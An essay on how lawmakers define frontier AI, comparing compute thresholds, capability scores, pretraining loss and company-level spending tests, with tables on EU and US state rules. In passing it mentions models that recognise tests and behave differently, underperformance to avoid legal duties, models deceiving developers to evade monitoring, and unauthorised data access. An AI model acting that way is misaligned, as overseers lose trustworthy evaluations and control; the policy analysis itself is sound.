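Compute still matters, though. GPT-6 Astra has the highest compute estimate in Epoch AI's database and is also one of the most capable models available. Every company near the frontier spends enormous sums on chips. The critique is therefore much stronger against a fixed number of operations per model than against the idea that advanced AI takes a lot of computing.

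Defenders of compute thresholds can accept much of this criticism, because Heim and Koessler proposed compute only as an initial filter. Kumar and Manning repeated that defence in 2025, in the paper that forecast the growing counts.

The forecast only slightly weakens this defence, provided that regulators have the staff to examine the extra models. Anthropic's disclosure weakens it more, because the 10^26 threshold missed some frontier models. Senate Bill 53 may still cover their developer, but only if that developer has also trained a larger model.

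The defence is stronger for the EU's threshold of 10^25 operations. A frontier model trained with somewhat less than 10^26 operations is still far above it, and the European Commission can designate models that fall below it. This advantage may not last long, because at the sixfold annual rate, algorithmic progress would make up for a tenfold gap in compute in about 15 months.

Lowering California's threshold to 10^25, as Anthropic has urged since June 2026, would cover more of the models it now misses, but also many others. Under Kumar and Manning's median forecast for the end of 2026, the lower threshold would cover 77 models instead of 24.

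## Can capability mark the line instead?

Lawmakers use training compute as a rough indicator of what a model can do. They could instead define advanced AI by capability, which outsiders could check more easily. The office company can't verify its supplier's compute figure, but it can test the model it pays for or look up its results on public benchmarks. It is harder to decide how much capability, and of what kind, makes a model advanced.

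### Comparing a model with the leaders

Several documents from 2023 and 2024 define the frontier by comparing models with one another, as the G7 governments did with the phrase "the most advanced AI systems". In July 2023, seven companies, including OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, made voluntary commitments to the White House. The commitments about particular models applied only to generative models "overall more powerful than the current industry frontier". The text listed GPT-4, Claude 2, PaLM 2 and Titan as examples of that frontier, so these commitments did not cover any model already on the market.

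In November 2023, 28 countries and the EU signed the Bletchley Declaration at a summit in Britain. The declaration describes frontier models as those that "match or exceed the capabilities present in today's most advanced models". Sixteen companies used almost the same words in the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at the Seoul summit in May 2024. A model that only matches the best existing one is a frontier model under the Bletchley and Seoul texts, but not under the White House commitments.

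None of these documents explains how to measure capability, or whether "current" and "today's" refer to the date of signing. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026), a proposal for independent audits of leading developers, defines frontier AI more precisely, as general-purpose models and systems whose performance is at most a year behind the state of the art.

The wording of a definition makes a large difference to which models count as advanced. The table applies each definition to the scores on Epoch AI's capability index as of 1 September 2026. The middle column gives only one possible way to make each definition measurable.

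| Definition | Possible reading | Models covered |
|---|---|---|
| White House, with the frontier fixed in July 2023 | Scores higher than GPT-4 | Every listed model from 2025 and 2026 |
| White House, with a moving frontier | Scored higher than every earlier model when released | 13 since September 2024 |
| Bletchley and Seoul | Has a margin of error that overlaps with the top model's | 11 |
| Brundage and colleagues | Scores at least as high as the best model of a year earlier | About 40 |

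If the frontier is fixed at its 2023 level, the White House wording would now cover Gemma 3 27B, a small model that scores 131 when the leader scores 162. If the frontier moves, the wording would leave out Claude Opus 5, which Anthropic released in July 2026, even though only two models scored higher and both were within the margin of error. Allowing for margins of error is fairer to models with nearly equal scores, but oddly, a model can then qualify because its score is uncertain.

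Relative definitions also have a logical flaw, because an unchanged model can leave the category when another overtakes it. GPT-5 had the highest score on the index from August 2025 until October, when OpenAI released GPT-5 Pro, which scored 0.3 points higher. Under the one-year rule, GPT-5 stopped being a frontier model in October 2026, although its weights and its ability to help someone write malicious software had not changed. The lead changes often. GPT-4 held it for about a year, but Epoch AI found that the next longest lead, by OpenAI's o1, lasted only a little over three months.

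Relative definitions are defensible because people understand the newest capabilities least and have had the least time to prepare for them. An old model also adds little danger if criminals can already use a better one. But if the better model's developer guards it carefully while anyone can download the old one, the old model may still be more useful to a criminal.

A relative threshold can also use compute. Kumar and Manning forecast how many models a year would be within a factor of ten of the largest training run so far. Their median stays at 14 to 16 from 2025 to 2028, with a 90 percent range of 6 to 35, while the number above any fixed threshold keeps rising. The count is stable because it depends mainly on how developers divide the total compute, not on how much that total grows. For example, at most two runs of the largest size are possible if each takes half of a year's training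 compute, but twenty are possible if each takes 5 percent.

A stable number of qualifying models makes it easier for a regulator to plan its staffing, but one company's decision can move the threshold for everyone. Epoch AI speculatively estimates that training xAI's Grok 4 took 5 × 10^26 operations, which would have put the threshold at a tenth of that, 5 × 10^25, in July 2025. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, at about 3.3 × 10^25, would have dropped out. GPT-5, released a month later at an estimated 6.6 × 10^25, would only just have qualified, although it scored higher than Grok 4.

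Any relative definition also requires a developer to know how capable its rivals' models are. Leading companies use some models internally without releasing them, so a developer can't be sure where the frontier is. If the leaders agreed to pause, other companies would catch up, and more models would fall into the category even though the best ones were no more dangerous than before.

### Naming the dangerous abilities

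A definition can avoid rankings by listing the capabilities a model must not have without safeguards. Companies already write such lists in their safety frameworks, which explain how they will manage severe risks. In a technical report, the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for frontier developers, describes how companies specify in advance which capabilities would pose an intolerable risk. One example is the ability to help people with basic technical backgrounds make and use chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons.

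The report also describes how a developer could test whether a model would help someone carry out a biological attack. Novices work through a simulation of the main steps, some with the model and some without it, and the testers measure how much the model improves their success rate. The result is much closer to the actual risk than a count of arithmetic operations, and it doesn't change when a rival releases a better model.

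But a developer can't run the experiment until it has trained the model. If the result decides whether a law applies, the law can't require precautions during training, even though someone could steal the weights before the tests are finished. A developer can estimate compute in advance, so a compute threshold doesn't have this problem.

Tests can also understate what a model can do, because an AI agent's results depend partly on its tools, its prompts and the software around the model. Apollo Research's *Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities* therefore gives two forecasts for tests of programming, cybersecurity and AI research, a lower one for an agent that nobody has optimised and a higher one for an optimised agent. A determined attacker might put more work into optimising an agent than the developer's testers did.

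Some models also recognise that they are being tested, and may then behave differently. In *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026), OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, expects this awareness to increase. A developer also has a reason not to try very hard for a high score if that score brings legal duties.

These weaknesses matter less in a company's own framework, because the company has already decided to test its new models. A law has to specify whose models need testing, and a list of dangerous abilities can't do that by itself. If the list were the only criterion, every company with a model, however small, would have to test novices on a simulated attack just to learn whether the law applied. The list is more useful once a measure that is easier to apply has narrowed down which models to test.

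### Scoring general ability

A general score would be a single number, like compute, but would measure what the finished model can do. According to the online notes *Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)*, Epoch AI calculates its index with item response theory, a method from educational testing that estimates pupils' abilities and the difficulty of the questions at the same time. The basic formula is

expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(C − D)))

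C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty, and a is how steeply scores on that benchmark rise with capability. A model whose capability equals the difficulty should score 50 percent. If a is 0.2, a model ten points above that level should score 88 percent, and one ten points below it should score 12 percent. A computer finds the values of C, D and a that best fit all the known results. The scale is arbitrary, so Epoch AI sets it to give Claude 3.5 Sonnet a score of 130 and GPT-5 a score of 150.

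The office company could look up the score of its supplier's model in a minute, which is an advantage over compute. But the scores are too imprecise for a sharp threshold. Claude Fable 5 had the highest score in Epoch AI's September data, at 162.5, with a 90 percent interval from 159.3 to 165.8. The best score has been rising by 14 points a year, so that interval covers more than five months of progress. Four models scored above 160, but all four intervals extended below it. A developer whose model scored just above a threshold could argue that it belonged below.

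Scores also change after release, because every new result can affect the whole calculation. Claude Fable 5 is 0.8 points ahead of GPT-5.5 Pro in the September data, but 0.3 points behind in the data for Epoch AI's analysis of how long each model led. Such revisions are less of a problem for researchers than for a company that needs to know whether a law applies to it.

A fixed score would cover more models every year, just as a fixed amount of compute does. A threshold of 150 would have covered only GPT-5 in August 2025 and about 40 models from ten developers a year later.

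Someone would also have to choose the benchmarks and keep their questions secret so that developers couldn't train on the answers. Anthropic calculates its own version of the index, mostly from internal benchmarks, and the online note *Epoch AI* warns that these scores aren't directly comparable with the public ones. A regulator that accepts each developer's own estimate of compute would therefore have to agree on a common set of tests before it could accept each developer's own score.

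### Pretraining loss as a measure

Pretraining loss can be calculated before anyone has turned the model into a product. A developer shows the model a text it hasn't seen and records the probability the model gives to each actual next token. The loss is

L = −(1/T) × (log p₁ + log p₂ + … + log p_T)

T is the number of tokens and each p is one of those probabilities. If the model gave every correct token a probability of 50 percent, the loss would be 0.69, using natural logarithms. Perplexity is the same measure on another scale, e^L. Here it is 2, as if the model were choosing between two equally likely tokens each time. OpenAI used a fixed set of text from its own code, according to Cotra and Denain.

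Pachocki proposed loss as a shared measure for pacing AI development. Developers would agree not to pass certain limits until they could understand and monitor their models well enough. The proposal is about when to stop, but a regulator could also use loss to decide which models a law covers. Loss is useful for this because nobody has to choose which tasks matter, and it is available before the later stages of training.

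Comparing models from different companies is harder, because companies divide text into tokens differently. Suppose two models predict a passage equally well, and the logarithms add up to −130 for each. If one divides the passage into 130 tokens and the other into 200, their losses are 1.00 and 0.65, and the second looks far more advanced. In the LessWrong post *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*, Davidmanheim (2026) points out that Anthropic uses many more tokens per word than OpenAI, so a naive comparison would make Anthropic's models look closer to any limit. Dividing the sum by the number of characters instead of tokens would fix this. In *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026) think that a third party could fairly easily build a shared dataset for all the leading companies.

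Kaplan considers loss an excellent research tool but has three objections to using it alone as a limit. The most important is that loss leaves out reinforcement learning, so a limit on it would have stopped GPT-4.5 before the more capable o3. Faisal reports that Kaplan thinks a model's loss usually indicates the least it can do, but not the most. A regulator could therefore reasonably include a model because its loss was low, but shouldn't exempt one because its loss was high.

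*Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (凤凰网科技, 2026) reports that Kaplan's other objections are about how companies would react. A developer could easily avoid the limit by changing its training method so that the loss got worse but the model didn't. Companies would also put more effort into reinforcement learning, which Kaplan thinks is more likely to produce models that act against people's intentions. Anthropic has evidence that flawed training environments contributed to some recent incidents. Anthropic relies heavily on reinforcement learning, so it has an interest in where any limit falls, but OpenAI's own models support Kaplan's main objection.

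Larsen and colleagues give an extreme example of how a developer might cheat. A model that can never produce the letter Z assigns zero probability to any text containing it, so its loss on that text is infinite, yet the model could still be extremely capable. An auditor would notice that trick immediately, but subtler cases would be harder to judge, such as a developer training its model to fill gaps in a text instead of predicting the next token. Larsen and colleagues still support a limit on loss as part of a wider agreement. Kaplan would add a score for the finished model, tests of whether it can evade monitoring, and a measure of how much AI is speeding up AI research.

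### The EU's mixture

The EU AI Act combines a relative definition with a fixed number and leaves room for judgement. Article 3(64) defines "high-impact capabilities", the test for systemic risk, in nearly the same words as the Bletchley Declaration. Lawmakers made this definition usable by adding a presumption, in Article 51, that models trained with more than 10^25 operations have such capabilities.

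Under Article 52, a developer that disputes the presumption bears the burden of proof, and the duties apply if the European Commission rejects its argument. A company that trained a model like Llama 3.1 405B today would have a strong case, because the model would be well above the threshold but more than 30 points behind the leader on Epoch AI's index.

Under this arrangement, models are less likely to leave the category when rivals improve, because the presumption doesn't lapse when better models appear. But if the definition is relative, an older model should eventually stop meeting it, and the longer its developer waits, the stronger the argument that the model no longer qualifies.

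The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold, on its own initiative or after an alert from a panel of independent scientists. It has to consider the criteria in Annex XIII:

| Criterion | What the Commission considers |
|---|---|
| Parameters | The size of the model |
| Data | The quality or size of the dataset, for example in tokens |
| Training compute | Operations, or estimates of cost, time and energy |
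| Inputs and outputs | Text, images or more specialised types, such as biological sequences |
| Benchmarks and evaluations | Range of tasks, adaptability, autonomy and access to tools |
| Reach in the EU market | Presumed high with at least 10,000 registered business users in the EU |
| End-users | The number registered |

Only the row on benchmarks and evaluations measures capability directly. The Act doesn't weight the criteria, so a developer can't calculate in advance whether the Commission will designate its model. A developer whose model is designated can ask for a reassessment after six months if it has new reasons.

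This power could matter for a model like DeepSeek-V4-Pro, a Chinese model from April 2026. Epoch AI estimates its training compute at 9.7 × 10^24 operations, just below the threshold, so the presumption would not apply if the estimate is right. Epoch AI also gives it a score of 149.7, almost the same as GPT-5's. Whether it matches "the most advanced" is debatable, because GPT-5.5 Pro, released a day earlier, scored about 12 points more. The Commission could reasonably decide either way, but it would have to examine the model and give reasons, which takes far more work than checking training compute against a threshold.

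The Commission designates general-purpose models, so the criterion on reach doesn't apply to a company that supplies only an office program, even though a successful one can easily have 10,000 business customers. If the company trained its own small general-purpose model and sold it to all those customers, the number of users would count towards designation, though a high number isn't enough by itself to make a model one with systemic risk.

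### Narrow models with dangerous abilities

A model that designs proteins or viruses may help someone make a weapon even if it can't write a letter. Measures of general ability are almost useless for such models. For example, a model that reads only genetic sequences can't take most of the tests in Epoch AI's index, and its loss on genetic data can't be compared with another model's loss on code.

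The governments at Bletchley anticipated this and included "relevant specific narrow AI" with potentially harmful capabilities in their description of the frontier. The companies at Seoul limited their commitments to general-purpose models and systems. The EU's lawmakers mentioned biological sequences in Annex XIII, but the Commission can use that annex only for general-purpose models. A specialised biological model therefore falls outside the rules on systemic risk, however dangerous it is. California's definition of a frontier model also excludes such a model, because the definition covers only foundation models, which are trained on broad data.

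President Biden's executive order, since revoked, set a separate, much lower compute threshold for biological models, but compute is a poor guide to what these models can do. Naming the ability would work better in principle. A law could cover any model that can design a more transmissible virus, even if it can do nothing else. But proving that a design works might require making the virus, so a regulator would have to rely on indirect evidence, such as how accurately the model predicts the properties of harmless viruses.

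## Should duties attach to the company rather than the model?

Training compute, benchmark scores and lists of dangerous abilities describe individual models. Under an entity-based trigger, duties attach to the company instead, and might cover everything it does with AI, including work that never leads to a product.

### The argument for looking at the company

Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025), in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, proposed that laws on frontier AI should cover the large businesses that develop it rather than particular models or uses. They note that American regulators approve individual drugs because what a maker does after a drug leaves the factory rarely makes it more dangerous. They contrast this with banking, where a failure in a bank's internal processes can suddenly make a safe financial product risky, so regulators supervise many financial firms as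 institutions. A widely used AI system is more like the bank's product, since its developer has to keep monitoring it and defending it against new attacks.

Some risks come from a developer's conduct rather than from any model. A developer might guard a new training method so badly that a foreign government steals it and trains powerful models of its own. The developer might also fail to vet an employee who then sabotages its safety systems, or quietly abolish the internal body meant to prevent such failures. Rules about how a developer handles its models wouldn't cover any of these cases.

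Ball and Ramakrishnan also worried about models that a company uses only internally. A developer could, for example, use a powerful model to trade on the financial markets without releasing it. The danger would depend partly on the staff, trading strategies and other software involved. Two models can also be more dangerous together than apart. One might be a very capable agent that knows nothing about making biological weapons, and the other a much weaker model that knows how to make them. A compute threshold might cover only the more capable model.

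A company-wide rule also avoids having to define a "new" model. Developers constantly fine-tune their models, combine them and connect them to other software, and a report on every small change would be useless. Ball and Ramakrishnan suggest that a company could instead report at regular intervals on major new capabilities or dangerous tendencies in anything it trains, stores or runs, and report major decisions in between. Somebody would still have to judge which decisions are major, but they would do so based on the risk, not on where one model ends and another begins.

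A spending threshold is also harder to avoid than a threshold for a single model. A developer near a compute threshold can choose favourable counting rules, or get similar results from several small models working together. To get below a spending threshold, it has to do less research or misreport its accounts. Ball and Ramakrishnan estimate that five to ten companies in the United States are at the frontier, and they expect the companies there to change more slowly than the models. Legislators would therefore have to revise a spending threshold less often.

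Their sample wording covers anyone who spent more than $1 billion in the previous calendar year, or plans to in the current one, on research aimed at developing "advanced artificial intelligence models". They offer the figure only as an illustration. The wording describes these models as trained on broad data and able to reason roughly as well as a typical person, or better. Rules that target companies therefore still need a description of advanced AI, and this one relies on the comparison with human intelligence that Schuett criticised.

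The vagueness does less harm here, though. The office company might not know whether fine-tuning a model on its letter templates counts as research of this kind, but it doesn't need to, because the work costs far less than a billion dollars.

### Small firms, rich firms and split firms

A test applied to the company can miss a small firm with a dangerous model. As algorithms improve, more firms can afford to build a model that would have been at the frontier a year or two earlier. Cheaper chips bring smaller firms above a fixed compute threshold, but they also let a firm build a better model each year while staying below a fixed spending threshold.

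Ball and Ramakrishnan take this objection seriously but reply that the leading companies would still pose distinctive risks and need their own rules, even if dangerous capabilities had spread widely. They admit they have no very good answer for models behind the frontier. They consider strict limits on who may possess or use powerful models, but worry about personal liberty and doubt that such limits would work without close international coordination. They are more confident about spending heavily to protect critical infrastructure from attack.

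The opposite error is to cover a rich company that does little advanced AI work. A supermarket chain may have far more revenue than most AI developers and use AI only to predict how much milk to order. Research spending is a better measure than revenue, but only if the law excludes unrelated research, since a large software company can spend billions on engineering that has nothing to do with training models.

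Revenue also lags behind capability, because a laboratory can raise money from investors and train a leading model before it sells anything. California's Senate Bill 53 uses revenue from the preceding calendar year, so a laboratory that launched its first product in January 2027 and earned $2 billion that year would not meet the revenue threshold until January 2028. Counting money raised from investors as well as sales would reduce this problem.

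A company could also try to avoid the law by dividing, say, $1.5 billion of research equally among three subsidiaries. Read literally, the sample wording would cover none of them, since each spends only $500 million. Ball and Ramakrishnan point out that courts and regulators already deal with this kind of evasion. Courts can disregard the legal separation between a company and its owners ("pierce the veil"), and banking regulators look at whether firms are under common control. Evasion would also be easy to notice because there are so few companies at the frontier. This is a good answer for subsidiaries, but a law can deal with them more simply by adding their spending together.

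### The California Report's four kinds of threshold

A month before Ball and Ramakrishnan published their paper, Bommasani and colleagues had advised California against "generic developer-level thresholds". They compared four kinds of threshold:

| Basis | Example for AI | Example from another field | Their view |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer | Number of employees | US firms with at most 10 employees are partly exempt from keeping injury records | Generally undesirable if generic |
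| Cost | Compute or money used for training | US plants need a permit if they could emit 100 or 250 tons of a pollutant a year | Should not be used alone |
| Model | Score on finding software vulnerabilities | The US limits lead in children's products | Promising, but people must agree on which tests to trust |
| Impact | Number of commercial users | The EU has extra rules for platforms with 45 million monthly users | Promising, but developers may not know the number |

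One recommendation is to start with the purpose of the rule. An exemption meant to help start-ups can reasonably depend on staff numbers or revenue. A rule against misuse should depend on tests of the model's relevant abilities, and a rule about large-scale disruption should depend on how widely people use the model.

Legislators may then change their choice for practical reasons. They should ask when the figure can be known, how hard it is to measure and whether outsiders can check it. If outsiders can't check it, companies may decide for themselves that a rule doesn't apply to them. Bommasani and colleagues warn that this can lead to widespread "null compliance", citing an earlier AI rule in New York.

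Their main example against developer-level thresholds was DeepSeek, a small Chinese company with a hugely influential model. They added that Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI might also look small by a conventional measure such as number of employees, while a generic threshold could cover big companies in other industries that were only experimenting with AI. The headcount example is convincing, but the argument is weaker for revenue, at least for Anthropic, given how much it now spends on compute.

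The two publications disagree less than they seem to. Bommasani and colleagues warned against customary measures that ignore the specifics of the AI industry. Spending on frontier research is a company-level measure that reflects those specifics, since it leaves out the supermarket chain and includes a laboratory with few employees. But it would still miss a company like DeepSeek, Bommasani and colleagues' main example, if that company spent too little, and this remains a problem for Ball and Ramakrishnan.

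### California's two-part tests

Legislators can also combine a model test with a company test, as California did in Senate Bill 53. The law applies to "frontier developers", which have trained or begun to train a foundation model using more than 10^26 operations, according to Inside Global Tech's *California Governor Signs Landmark AI Safety Legislation* (2025). It adds requirements for "large frontier developers", such as publishing a safety framework. A frontier developer is large if it and its affiliates had combined revenue of more than $500 million in the previous calendar year, according to Regulatory Oversight's *California Charts the Frontier with First Law Setting Reporting and Compliance Requirements* (2025).

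The revenue test was a late addition. In an analysis of an earlier version, the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection described adding a $100 million test to avoid overburdening smaller start-ups, and legislators later raised the figure to $500 million. Compute is a proxy for danger, but revenue is a proxy for a company's ability to pay for compliance, so low revenue is not evidence that a company's model is safe.

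On 7 December 2026, California legislators introduced two bills that set company thresholds by research spending instead of revenue. One of them, AB 1, would strengthen Senate Bill 53. AB 1's strongest requirements would apply to frontier developers that spend more than $100 million a year on frontier AI research and development, according to Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan's *ASSURE Act AI Safety Standards, Uniform Review, and Enforcement Act* (2026). Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *RTFB* that the bill would also lower the model threshold to 10^25.

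The other bill, State Senator Josh Becker's SB 27, is aimed at "very large frontier developers". Among other things, it would limit the share of their computing that they may use for frontier research. These developers have spent more than $1 billion on frontier research in the past 12 months, counting compute and staff pay, and have trained at least one model above 10^25 FLOP (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, *Analyzing SB 27*, 2026).

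| Measure | Status in December 2026 | Model test | Company test for the strictest duties |
|---|---|---|---|
| Senate Bill 53 | In force | Above 10^26 | Revenue above $500 million in the preceding calendar year, with affiliates |
| AB 1 | Proposed | Above 10^25 | More than $100 million a year on frontier research |
| SB 27 | Proposed | Above 10^25 | More than $1 billion on frontier research in the past 12 months |

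Measuring companies by research spending instead of revenue solves most of the problem of late revenue. A laboratory with no customers still has to pay for chips and researchers, and SB 27's 12-month period doesn't depend on the start of a new calendar year. Research spending is also reasonable evidence that a company can afford to comply, since it already had the money for research.

Both bills could still change or fail, and a federal draft described in Newsweek's *California Unveils AI Bills as States Tighten Rules* (2026) could override parts of them. The existing act's coverage isn't fully settled either. According to *Trust but Verify* (2026), a Carnegie report on putting Senate Bill 53 into practice, California still has to decide which companies should be subject to such policies.

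Under each of the three measures, a company faces the strictest duties only if it meets both a model test and a spending or revenue test. This prevents the law from covering rich companies with ordinary AI, but it also misses every company that either test alone would miss.

Lifland and colleagues, who support SB 27 and have advised one of its co-sponsors, expect companies to exploit this. They report that the $1 billion threshold counts only research spending on models above 10^25. A laboratory that spent $2.2 billion on research for models just below 10^25 and $800 million on larger ones would not count as a very large frontier developer, despite spending three times the threshold in total. Avoiding the threshold this way becomes easier every year, because better algorithms make the smaller models more useful.

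They also worry that large developers could outsource research to start-ups. A start-up could use a large developer's model to look for better training methods without the limits in SB 27, and the developer might then obtain the results. Rules on common control might not prevent this, since the two companies might be connected only by a contract.

Another objection is that rules for frontier companies protect those companies from competition. Mowshowitz expects this objection to AB 1 and SB 27, and replies that the bills would put OpenAI, Anthropic and Google at a disadvantage because the meaningful restrictions apply only to frontier laboratories. That is a good reply about small competitors. However, a company spending $90 million a year on frontier research would still have a reason to stay below AB 1's $100 million threshold, so the bill could discourage some growth.

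### Three invented firms

The table applies each test, and a plain revenue test for comparison, to three hypothetical firms. The first is a start-up that has raised a lot of money and trained a strong model but has few customers. The second is a retailer with enormous sales that has trained a small model to answer questions about deliveries. The third is a leading AI laboratory.

| | Start-up | Retailer | Leading laboratory |
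|---|---|---|---|
| Revenue last year | $30 million | $40 billion | $12 billion |
| Frontier research spending | $250 million | None | $9 billion |
| Compute for its largest model | 1.2 × 10^26 | 5 × 10^23 | 6 × 10^26 |
| **Revenue above $500 million, with no model test** | Not covered | Covered | Covered |
| **Ball and Ramakrishnan's sample wording** | Not covered | Not covered | Covered |
| **Senate Bill 53** | Frontier developer, but not large | Not covered | Large frontier developer |
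| **AB 1** | Large frontier developer | Not covered | Large frontier developer |
| **SB 27** | Not a very large frontier developer | Not covered | Very large frontier developer |

The plain revenue test gives the worst results, because it covers the retailer's delivery chatbot and misses the start-up's strong model. All three Californian tests leave out the retailer because its model is far too small, but they differ on the start-up. The start-up has only the basic duties under Senate Bill 53 because it earns so little, but it would have the strongest ones under AB 1 because it spends so much.

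If the retailer bought the start-up, the two companies would become affiliates. Their combined revenue would make the start-up a large frontier developer under Senate Bill 53, although its model would be no more dangerous than before. The new classification makes sense if revenue shows who can afford to comply, because the start-up would now have a rich owner.

The results also depend heavily on how much compute the start-up used. If it had trained an equally good model more efficiently, with 8 × 10^25 operations, it would have no duties under Senate Bill 53, but AB 1 would still treat it as large. With 9 × 10^24 operations, it would fall outside all three. A strong model can need that little compute. DeepSeek-V4-Pro, for example, used an estimated total of just below 10^25 operations.

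The laboratory could escape Senate Bill 53 in the same way. If its largest model had taken 8 × 10^25 operations to train, the laboratory would not count as a frontier developer, despite its $12 billion in revenue and $9 billion in research spending. A spending test alone would work better for duties that concern the whole company, such as protecting its secrets or limiting its research. A firm that spends billions on frontier research is plainly a frontier company, and adding a model test mainly lets it avoid those duties.

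A spending threshold of $1 billion would miss the start-up, even though its model may be dangerous. Legislators could instead cover any company that meets either a model threshold or a spending threshold, an option that Ball and Ramakrishnan mention but don't develop. A law that applied to anyone with a model above 10^26 or more than $1 billion in frontier research spending would cover the start-up and the laboratory but not the retailer. It would be a poor basis for identical duties, however, because the start-up has far less money and may have only one model to look after.

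## How do duties change from one side of the line to the other?

Few laws on advanced AI impose the same duties on every company they cover. The EU has one set of duties for all general-purpose AI models and adds a heavier set for those with systemic risk. California, New York and Illinois have a light set for all frontier developers and a heavier one for large frontier developers. All three states use thresholds of 10^26 operations and $500 million in revenue. South Korea has a single set of safety duties that starts at 10^26 operations. The table shows the rules as of December 2026.

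| Tier | Main duties | Maximum penalty | Start |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU, all general-purpose AI models | Technical documentation, information for companies that build on the model, a copyright policy, a public summary of training content | €15 million or 3 percent of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher | August 2025, with fines possible from August 2026 |
| EU, models with systemic risk (presumed above 10^25) | The same, plus evaluation, risk reduction, reports of serious incidents, cybersecurity | The same | The same |
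| California, every frontier developer | A short report on each new frontier model, incident reports within 15 days, no misleading statements about catastrophic risk, whistleblower protection | No fine, but employees can sue over retaliation | January 2026 |
| California, large frontier developers | The same, plus a public safety framework, summaries of risk assessments, quarterly reports to the state on internal use, an anonymous channel for staff | $1 million per violation | January 2026 |
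| New York, every frontier developer | As in California, but with 72 hours to report incidents and no whistleblower rules | No fine | January 2027 |
| New York, large frontier developers | The same, plus a framework, risk summaries, quarterly reports, a filing on ownership and a share of the regulator's costs | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | January 2027 |
| Illinois, every frontier developer | As in California, but with 72 hours to report incidents | No fine | January 2027 |
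| Illinois, large frontier developers | The same, plus New York's extra duties, an anonymous channel for staff and a yearly independent audit | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | January 2027, but January 2028 for the framework and audit |
| South Korea, systems at or above 10^26 | Risk management throughout the system's life, user protection, reports to the government | 30 million won (about $20,000) | January 2026 |

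### The EU's two tiers

A company is a provider under the AI Act if it places a general-purpose AI model on the EU market, wherever it is based, according to the amended text in Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026). The European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026) explains that a provider's basic duties are mostly about information. Every provider must adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the content it used for training. Providers must also document their models for the authorities and for companies that build on them, unless the model is open-source and doesn't have systemic risk. Developers already have most of the technical information needed for the documentation. The training summary is probably the least welcome duty, because competitors and copyright owners can read it.

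Providers of models with systemic risk must also evaluate those models, reduce the dangers they find, track and report serious incidents, and protect the models from attack. The dangers include weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation and AI that escapes human control. According to the text reproduced in Eduverse's *General-purpose AI models*, a provider that follows neither the EU's code of practice nor an official European standard must convince the Commission that its own methods are adequate.

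The Commission must also publish a list of models with systemic risk and keep it up to date, under a provision reproduced by the law firm Hannes Snellman. This might help the office company, because a customer could look up its supplier's model without knowing the training compute.

The maximum fine in both tiers is €15 million, or 3 percent of turnover for companies with more than €500 million in turnover. On 2 August 2026, the Commission's AI Office gained the power to impose fines. It can also demand documents, test a model, order changes and, in serious cases, have a provider withdraw the model from the market. Wilson Sonsini's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026) reports that the office prefers to start with "technical compliance dialogues", so a developer should usually hear about a problem long before it faces a fine.

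The July 2026 amendments postponed the duties for high-risk AI systems but not those for general-purpose models (Steptoe, *EU AI Act Amendments Enter Into Force*). However, providers have until 2 August 2027 to comply for general-purpose models they placed on the market before 2 August 2025. OpenAI launched GPT-5 on 7 August 2025 (Rijo, 2026, *Explaining frontier model*), five days after that cutoff, so the two extra years do not apply to it.

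### California, New York and Illinois

A frontier developer with modest revenue has little to do under the three state laws. California's Senate Bill 53, archived in full by AGORA, requires it to publish seven facts about each new frontier model: the developer's website, a way to contact it, the release date, the languages, the types of output, the intended uses and any general restrictions. The developer can put these on one web page or in the model card it would probably publish anyway.

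The developer must also report "critical safety incidents", but few events qualify. The theft of a model's weights or loss of control over a model counts only if someone dies or is injured as a result. Harm from a "catastrophic risk" also counts, but only if a single incident kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes more than $1 billion in damage. A model deceiving its own developer to get around monitoring is the only kind of incident that counts without harm, and it must happen outside a test designed to provoke it and in a way that shows a materially greater catastrophic risk. Carnegie's *Trust but Verify* mentions models that gained unauthorised access to outside databases, but such access alone would not be reportable.

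Most of the duties apply to large frontier developers. Each must publish and follow a safety framework that covers ten topics, including how it decides whether a model's capabilities are dangerous, how it protects unreleased weights and how it manages risks from models it uses only internally. How hard it is to comply therefore depends on what the developer promises, and a company that promises little takes on less legal risk.

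Only large frontier developers face fines in the three states. A smaller developer that ignores an incident or never publishes its seven facts breaks the law but faces no civil penalty under the acts. Its duties are therefore close to voluntary, except that in California its employees can sue if it punishes them for raising an alarm.

New York's legislators first passed a stricter version of the RAISE Act. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025 but objected that it would impose broad obligations "without adequate specificity", according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). In March 2026 she signed amendments that brought it close to California's act. The amendments replaced a compute-based test for large developers with the $500 million revenue test. They also cut the maximum penalties to a tenth of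 their original size, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*: a first violation can cost $1 million instead of $10 million, and a later one $3 million instead of $30 million.

The amended New York text, the State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026), still differs from California's law. A large developer must describe "in detail" how it handles each of the ten topics, whereas in California it describes how it "approaches" them. It must also file a statement with the state's financial regulator every two years, and a missing statement costs $1,000 a day. If the company is privately held, the statement must name anyone who owns 5 percent or more. The regulator can add reporting requirements without a new vote. Universities in the state are exempt for academic research.

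Illinois became the first state to require independent audits when its governor signed Senate Bill 315 in July 2026 (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, 2026). The *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (Illinois General Assembly), in the version the state senate passed, requires a large frontier developer to hire an auditor every year, starting in January 2028 or 90 days after the developer first qualifies, whichever is later. Neither may have a financial interest in the other, and the developer can't make payment depend on the result. The auditor sees unredacted documents and reports on whether the developer has substantially complied. The developer then has 30 days to publish a summary and a redacted copy of the report.

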